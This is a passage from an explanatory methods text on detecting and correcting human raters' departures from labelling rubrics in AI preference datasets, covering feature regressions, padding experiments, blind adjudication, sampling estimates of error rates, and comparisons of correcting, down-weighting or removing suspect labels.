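3. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
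4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choices from the feature and the difference in word count.

The last stage resembles the two-term model above, except that length is now the control and there is no rubric score. The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets. Some of the effects were large:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
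| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers and vote. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer usually refused a toxic request correctly, and the other often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores did not fall. The search had found a small group of labels that did a lot of harm as training data, but they did not depart from a rubric,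 because the voters were expressing their own preferences.

Community Alignment records who gave each label, so the researchers could estimate a separate coefficient for each rater. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. In a project that forbids judging by length, the same analysis could single out R4.

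To test a rubric about facts with this method, a developer would have to add adjudicated error counts to the regression. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Without the error counts, a preference for accurate answers could look like an off-rubric preference for any feature that tends to accompany them.

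Other methods search for features with language models alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts a short list of written principles that would let a model reproduce the raters' choices. A developer could compare this list with the rubric and look for principles that match no clause. Movva and colleagues compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* on five datasets. They found that 43 of their 50 leading features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) select features by how well they help a language model reconstruct the texts. They report that preference models built on these features did at least as well as models built on features written by experts.

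These results support using automatic search to find criteria that raters may have used. However, Movva and colleagues caution that raters didn't necessarily use a feature just because it predicts their choices.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Longer answers may be better in a way that the rubric rewards but R doesn't measure. Suppose the rubric gives serious errors more weight, while R only counts errors. If two answers had equal counts and raters chose the longer one because its errors were trivial, they would be applying the rubric. An adjudicator can check this by scoring the pairs under the rubric's full text. If the longer answers are clearer and the rubric covers only facts, the raters did use another criterion, but it was clarity rather than length.

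The result for sustainability in Community Alignment is a good example of a missing quality. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability generally had little to do with what the user had asked, so the raters were probably rewarding relevance. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

The error counts may also be wrong. Suppose raters ignore length, but some of the 400 "ties" really have a correct answer. If the longer answer is correct in 75% of these, as in the R4 example, raters who are right 90% of the time will choose the longer answer in 70% of them. Then 300 of the 400 ties would have to be miscounted for the longer answer to win 260 times. An adjudicator who rechecked 20 of the ties would soon notice errors on that scale.

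Scoring errors can more easily explain small effects. If a tenth of 10,000 apparent ties are miscounted in the same way, the longer answer will win about 5,200 times, which is four standard deviations above chance, even though no rater considered length. With a large dataset, the developer should therefore check whether plausible scoring errors could produce an effect as large as the one observed, not just whether the effect is statistically significant.

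Raters may instead be responding to a feature correlated with length, such as bulleted lists, which long answers often contain. Suppose that in 200 of the 400 pairs only the longer answer has a list, and in the other 200 the formatting is the same. If raters respond only to length, the longer answer should win about 130 times in each group. If they respond only to lists, it should win about 160 times in the first group and 100 in the second.

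Movva and colleagues made a similar check on LMArena, where answers that avoided sexual content tended to lose. The effect was unchanged after they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so a dislike of explicit refusals does not explain it. Checks like this work only for features that someone has measured.

If the rubric doesn't mention length, a preference for longer answers in tied pairs breaks no rule, however strong the statistical evidence for it is. If the rubric told raters to prefer the more detailed answer when the error counts were equal, the developer would instead have to explain the 140 choices of the shorter one. The data are the same under all three rubrics, so whether raters broke a rule depends on the rubric's text and can't be determined from the regression. A rubric that doesn't mention length has to be revised before anyone can hold raters to a rule about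 it.

A search through many features will find some apparent effects by chance, just as checking many raters does. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of features, 32, raises the cutoff to about 3.2 standard deviations. The length effect, at six, is well above that. For weaker effects, the developer can search for features in one half of the data and test them in the other. This also gives a fairer estimate of their size, because a feature picked for its large effect usually looks somewhat stronger than it is. Movva and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when checking their descriptions of features, but not when estimating effects on the choices. Chance could explain some of the smallest effects, but not a drop of 31 points in a large dataset.

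### Editing one feature at a time

An experiment can control for unmeasured correlated features if it changes only the suspected feature. It is hard to isolate one feature by giving a model a style instruction. When Hosking and colleagues asked for cautious answers, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers also tended to be shorter. To test length, the developer can instead pad an existing answer with sentences that repeat a point or restate the question. An adjudicator then confirms that the padding added no factual claims and removed no errors.

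Suppose X and Y are two short answers with the same number of errors. Half the raters compare a padded X with the original Y, and the other half compare the original X with a padded Y. If X is better written, it has that advantage in both groups, so the difference between the groups reflects the padding. If padding has as much influence as length seemed to have in the 400 ties, raters will choose X about 65% of the time in the first group and 35% in the second. With 100 judgements in each group, spread over many pairs, this difference would be more than four standard errors.

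The developer can then repeat the test on pairs that aren't tied, padding the answer that has one more error. These pairs measure departures directly, because choosing the padded answer violates the rubric. In 200 judgements, raters who use length only to break ties would make about 20 wrong choices. The number would be about 34 if all raters gave length some weight, and about 74 if three in ten raters always picked the longer answer.

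Padding might cause wrong choices by hiding errors rather than by making the answer more attractive. If raters also list the errors they find in each answer, the developer can tell which happened. A rater who finds the padded answer's extra error and still chooses that answer has used another criterion.

An experiment can also test something other than the question that prompted it. After their regression, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated two replies to each, one convincingly agreeing with the mistaken user and one correcting the user and explaining why. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, and the two replies differed in truth as well as in agreement. The experiment therefore shows that people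 can be fooled by a persuasive falsehood, but not that the raters of HH favoured agreement for its own sake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in preference models to their training data and reduces them by training the models on examples edited to target particular features.

### Restating the clause and asking the raters

If an experiment confirms that length matters, the developer can test whether raters have forgotten or misunderstood the rule. One group relabels 200 tied pairs under the original instructions, and another relabels the same pairs with "ignore length" displayed above each one. The first group is a control, since some labels will change on a second reading anyway.

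If the reminder has no effect, the longer answer should win about 130 times in both groups. If the reminder removes the habit completely, the longer answer should win about 100 times in the second group, three standard errors fewer than in the first. A result well below 100 would mean that raters had overcorrected and now favoured short answers, which also breaks the clause. The developer should also include some untied pairs to check that the reminder leads raters to make more correct choices, rather than only changing how often they choose the longer answer.

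Some evidence suggests that showing raters the criteria changes their judgements. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked answers for a list of errors and from people who had never seen the list. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores followed the errors more closely. The first group had marked the errors themselves, so part of the difference may come from raters keeping their scores consistent with their own marks. The study didn't test whether reminding raters of the rubric makes them stop using a criterion that it excludes.

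Interviews can reveal misunderstandings that no regression would show. The developer might ask a rater to explain the rule in their own words, then discuss a few pairs with them, including some where the longer answer is wrong. A rater who describes the task as choosing "the more complete answer" has probably misread the rubric. A rater who explains the rule correctly but keeps choosing long answers with more errors has some other problem.

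The experiment with secretly swapped preferences suggests that people's accounts of their own choices are only partly reliable. Written reasons still carry some information. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare raters' explanations for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment with the features active in each pair. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% that matched at least one of four random inactive features.

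The developer should hold the interviews after the experiments, because a rater who has just answered questions about length will probably pay attention to it in the next batch.

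## Is the rater or the rubric at fault, and what should be done with the label?

A developer who has shown that length influenced raters still has to decide what to do with individual labels. A flagged label may violate the rubric, but it may also depend on a clause that careful people interpret differently, or the rubric may not cover the case. Each problem needs a different fix, and reversing every flagged label will make some correct labels wrong.

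### How a flag becomes a finding

To turn a flag into a finding, an adjudicator works out what the rubric requires before looking at what the rater did:

1. The developer gives the adjudicator the prompt, both answers and the version of the rubric that the rater used, but hides the recorded label, the rater's identity and the reason for the flag.
2. The adjudicator decides which labels the rubric allows, and writes down the clause and the facts that settle the case.
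3. The developer reveals the recorded label. If it isn't one of the allowed labels, it is a departure.
4. A second adjudicator repeats the first two steps. If the two disagree about a fact, they can look it up. If they agree on the facts but read the clause differently, the clause is ambiguous.

An adjudicator who sees the label first might look for a reading of the rubric that supports it. If they know someone flagged the label, they might instead look for a reading that makes it wrong.

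Few published projects describe anything this thorough. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Where several people had labelled each item, 34% of the papers chose the final label by majority vote, 14% had a skilled person decide, and 46% didn't clearly report their method. A majority vote doesn't record reasons, so it can't show whether the outvoted rater broke a clause of the rubric or read it differently.

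### Asking raters to judge their own explanations

Raters can supply some of the missing reasons. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people, including one of the researchers, label 500 pairs of statements on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters decided whether the first statement made the second true, made it false or left the question open. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each choice in a sentence, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total.

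At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations with the writers' names removed and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they could cost as much as $5. One rater marked the second statement as true, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all four raters rejected this explanation, including the rater who wrote it. Another rater marked the second statement as false because the price was in cents. Two of the other three accepted that explanation, but its author no longer did, so the label counted as an error. All four accepted the explanation that the first statement gives only a low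 price and no maximum, so the second could be true or false.

Raters stood by 89% of their explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three raters accepted. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 valid labels, so errors explained only part of the disagreement.

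The researchers then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspect. A random order would put about 15 errors in the top 100. The best method based on training dynamics put about 24 there. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, put 46 there, and ranking by the other raters' judgements of the explanations put 47 there. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.

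Most false alarms from GPT-4 and the human raters were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. At most 11 of their top 100 were valid labels on items with only one valid label. These methods were therefore good at finding items that divide people, but much worse at identifying which labels on those items were wrong.

When a rater later rejects their own explanation, that is good evidence of a slip or a misreading. Approval is weaker evidence that the rating follows the rubric, because a rater who still misunderstands the rule will approve the same explanation a month later. R4 might write "the longer answer is more complete" for every pair and stand by it each time. In a project with a rubric, the adjudicator therefore has to compare the explanation with the rubric clause, whether or not the rater still agrees with it.

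### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of answers where raters disagreed about which answer was better. Not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. To test the scheme, three of them classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100%.

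| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
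| | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from raters' errors, but the table can't establish this because none of its ten causes is a misclick or a misread instruction. The class that the workshop version of *Diverging Preferences* calls "Genuine Errors" covers mistakes in the models' answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others did.

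HelpSteer2's raters scored overall helpfulness, which leaves room for different preferences about length. Under R4's rubric, if two raters disagreed about which of two responses of different lengths was better, at least one would be wrong unless the responses had the same number of errors.

Disagreement also depends on how the developer asks the question. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's feedback data in two formats. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose the better answer and recorded how much better it was. Each pair went to two students, who labelled it in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

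Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for preferences. But the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The students' separate scores implied the same preference as their direct choice in only 60% of cases.

Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the item. Some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency, though, because nobody labelled the same pairs twice in the same format. Even so, one round of disagreement isn't enough reason for a developer to discard a pair as hopelessly ambiguous.

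### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Adjudicators can also disagree with a rater because the two answered different questions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes for *Judging facts, judging norms*: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

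For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or texts. One group recorded which of the three features each item had, without seeing the code. If a person ticked any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then gave their reasons. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

In principle the two procedures should give the same result, but people found more violations when asked only about features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the people who judged features about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

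This complicates the checks described earlier that compute a label from a rater's separate answers. Suppose a rater decides whether an answer breaks a safety policy, and an adjudicator records only whether it contains each prohibited feature. The adjudicator will probably find more violations, even if both are careful. They should answer the same question, and the rubric should state whether the separate answers or the overall verdict determines the label. The gap should be smaller for a rule such as "choose the answer with fewer factual errors", where raters can be lenient only about borderline errors.

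The choice of label also affects trained models. When the researchers trained models on labels computed from features and tested them on people's verdicts, the loss of accuracy matched that from adding 20 to 40% label noise. This comparison treats the verdicts as correct, but if a developer's rubric makes the features decisive, the labels computed from features are the appropriate standard.

### What to do with each finding

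The adjudicator's written reason determines the next step:

| Finding | The label | The cause |
|---|---|---|
| A clause settles the case, and the label conflicts with it | Correct it | Show the rater the clause |
| The clause has more than one reasonable reading | Set it aside, then relabel the pair | Revise the clause |
| No clause covers the case | Keep every rater's label | Add a clause only if the project needs a single answer |
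| One rater repeats the same departure | Review that rater's past labels | Retrain the rater, then test them again |

For example, one answer gives a city's population from an old census without its date. Under a rubric that counts factual errors, one adjudicator may call this an error because the figure is no longer true, and another may accept it because the figure was once correct. The developer could add to the rubric: "An undated figure counts as an error if it is more than five years old." Raters who had accepted the figure did not depart from the old rubric, so their labels shouldn't count against them.

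After the revision, the developer has to relabel every pair that the new sentence could affect, including those that nobody flagged. Otherwise the dataset will mix two standards. Klie and colleagues recommend labelling in batches, so that the developer knows which version of the guidelines applied to each label. Among the papers in their survey that used human annotation, 22% reported correcting labels, but only 10% reported refining their guidelines or labelling scheme. The true shares may be higher, because the survey could count only what the papers reported.

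Raters can also misread a clause that isn't ambiguous. If adjudicators consistently agree on what a clause means but most raters get it wrong, those raters' labels depart from the rubric, and the raters probably need better training or a plainer explanation. If the adjudicators disagree, the developer should revise the clause before using it to judge anyone.

Where the rubric gives no answer, the developer can keep the disagreement and use it in training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer clearly higher than the other even when people were divided. They built a reward model that predicts each answer's average score and how widely people's opinions of it vary. On MultiPref, it matched people's preferences about as often as a standard model (66.4% compared with 66.3%). It was better at telling divided pairs from pairs on which people agreed, with an AUC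 of 0.615 compared with 0.458, where guessing would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.615 is still too low for sorting individual pairs reliably.

R4 always picks the longer answer, so the developer should explain the clause and then test R4 on new gold items in which the shorter answer is correct. R4 should return to ordinary work only after passing. The old labels are harder to repair, because the developer can't tell from R4's 1,000 choices which ones depart from the rubric. An adjudicator could check every pair, or a compliant rater could relabel them all, which would reduce the expected number of wrong labels from 250 to about 100.

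If retraining fails, the developer may have to take the rater off the project. Klie and colleagues recommend marking that person's labels to be redone. They also recommend paying for the completed work unless there is compelling evidence of extensive fraud. Deleting the labels without replacing them can change what the data represent. In PluriHarms, dropping inconsistent raters reportedly flipped 18.6% of the majority labels.

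### Estimating how many labels depart

Some flags are wrong and the detector misses some departures, so the number of flags is not a reliable count of departures. To estimate the true number, the adjudicator has to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged labels.

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 labels. The adjudicator reviews 100 flagged labels and confirms 60 departures, then reviews 200 unflagged labels and finds 6. The estimate is

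departures = 500 × 60/100 + 9,500 × 6/200 = 300 + 285 = 585

About 5.9% of the labels therefore depart from the rubric. The detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 60%, and its recall (the share of departures it catches) is 300/585, or about 51%.

A developer who assumed that all the unflagged labels were correct would report 300 departures, about half the estimate. One who pooled the samples would find 66 departures in 300 reviewed labels and report a rate of 22%. That rate is nearly four times too high because flagged labels make up a third of the reviewed labels but only a twentieth of the dataset.

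The estimate of 585 is still rough. Each departure in the unflagged sample stands for 47.5 labels, and the 95% range for departures among the unflagged labels is about 105 to 610. If the figure of 300 flagged departures is right, recall could be from 33% to 74%. Reviewing 1,000 unflagged labels and finding 30 departures would narrow the range to about 195 to 405, and recall to between 43% and 61%. Extra reviews are therefore more useful on unflagged labels than on flagged ones.

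The adjudicator's mistakes also matter most there. If an adjudicator catches every real departure but wrongly marks 1% of correct labels as departures, finding 6 departures in 200 labels corresponds to a true rate of (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 2%. That would mean 192 unflagged departures instead of 285. A second adjudicator should check each of the six, and the developer should mix flagged and unflagged labels in random order so that neither adjudicator knows which is which.

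The missed departures can also show what kind of error the detector overlooks. If five of the six labels wrongly favour the longer answer, the detector may have learned the raters' habit of preferring longer answers. Six labels are too few to prove this, but they give the developer a reason to test the detector on pairs in which the shorter answer is correct.

Published error rates often come from samples of this size or smaller. In a survey by Klie and colleagues, only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 labels, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The median error rate was 6%. At that rate, a sample of 200 labels would contain 12 errors, giving a 95% range of about 3 to 10%. These samples are too small, so Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 labels, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

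But a larger sample can't make up for a poor review. TACRED is a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected all the labels and put the rate at 23.9%. Sample size is unlikely to explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 wrong ones, but the creators found about 20, seven standard deviations fewer. The two reviews probably applied different standards, or the creators overlooked many errors.

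### Correcting, down-weighting or removing labels

Once the developer knows the detector's precision, it is possible to compare ways of treating the 500 flagged labels:

| Treatment | Wrong labels left | Labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 585 | 10,000 | 5.9% |
| Reverse all 500 | 485 | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| Give all 500 half weight | 435 | 9,750 | 4.5% |
| Remove all 500 | 285 | 9,500 | 3.0% |
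| Review all 500 and correct the 300 departures | 285 | 10,000 | 2.9% |

In the half-weight row, each flagged label counts as half a label. Reversing every flagged label corrects 300 labels but makes 200 correct ones wrong. Reversal would leave a smaller share of wrong labels than removal only if more than 97% of the flags were right. Reviewing the flagged labels before correcting them gives the best result, but an adjudicator has to examine 500 pairs.

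Experiments with trained models have also favoured removal over automatic reversal. *Clean First, Align Later* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four preference datasets. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. In the most successful version, the researchers removed or reversed the labels that a majority of six public reward models rejected. A different reward model then scored the trained model's answers:

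| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing labels did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. To find out why, the researchers read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without information about the products. The models' answers to such prompts were often generic or invented, so reversing the label couldn't make the pair useful. In addition, some of the suspect labels were correct.

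These findings support removing pairs that are poor training material, but they don't show that the raters broke a rubric. The benchmark has no verified labels, so it can't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. The final scores also come from a reward model, which may share preferences with the six that cleaned the data.

Removing labels can also do harm. When the researchers removed the HelpSteer2 labels that GPT-4o disagreed with, the average score fell from 6.51 to 5.66. On UltraFeedback, they used reward models trained on that dataset to remove 10% to 40% of the pairs, and the score fell at every level they tried. They suggest removing 20% to 30% usually works best, but results vary too much between datasets for that to be a safe default.

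Reversing labels has worked better in a project with stronger evidence about which labels were correct. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked labels against a guideline written for each pair, and had to use a search engine for factual questions. Language models then labelled more pairs after being given similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained reward models on the results and used them to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. When they reversed the labels of the discarded pairs and added them back, their reward models improved consistently.

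The two projects differ in scale, label source and measure of success, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reversing labels. A plausible reason their results differ is that Liu, Zeng and colleagues had better grounds for believing that the rejected answer was the right one. An adjudicator who can cite the rubric clause that decides between the answers has even better grounds for that belief.

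Down-weighting keeps doubtful labels but reduces their influence. Huang and colleagues weighted labels by each rater's estimated accuracy, which generally improved the models they trained. *Clean First, Align Later* tested a related method, a DPO variant designed to tolerate wrong labels. Cleaning the data still helped this method, as removing the labels that the six reward models rejected raised its scores on all four datasets, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on HH.

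None of these experiments involved a known habit like R4's, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose again that R4 supplies a tenth of the labels, that compliant raters supply the rest, and that the reward model fits the pooled choices exactly. The table shows how far the correct answer leads in score:

| Treatment of R4's labels | Lead when the shorter answer is correct | Lead when the longer answer is correct |
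|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 1.45 | 2.31 |
| Give them half weight | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| Remove only the departures | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| Remove all of them | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Correct the departures | 2.31 | 2.31 |

Half weight reduces the tilt toward long answers but leaves more than half of it. Removing only the departures leaves a small tilt, because all of R4's remaining labels favour the longer answer. The tilt disappears if the developer removes all of R4's labels or corrects the departures. Correction also gives the correct answers a slightly larger lead, but it requires an adjudicator to check every pair first.
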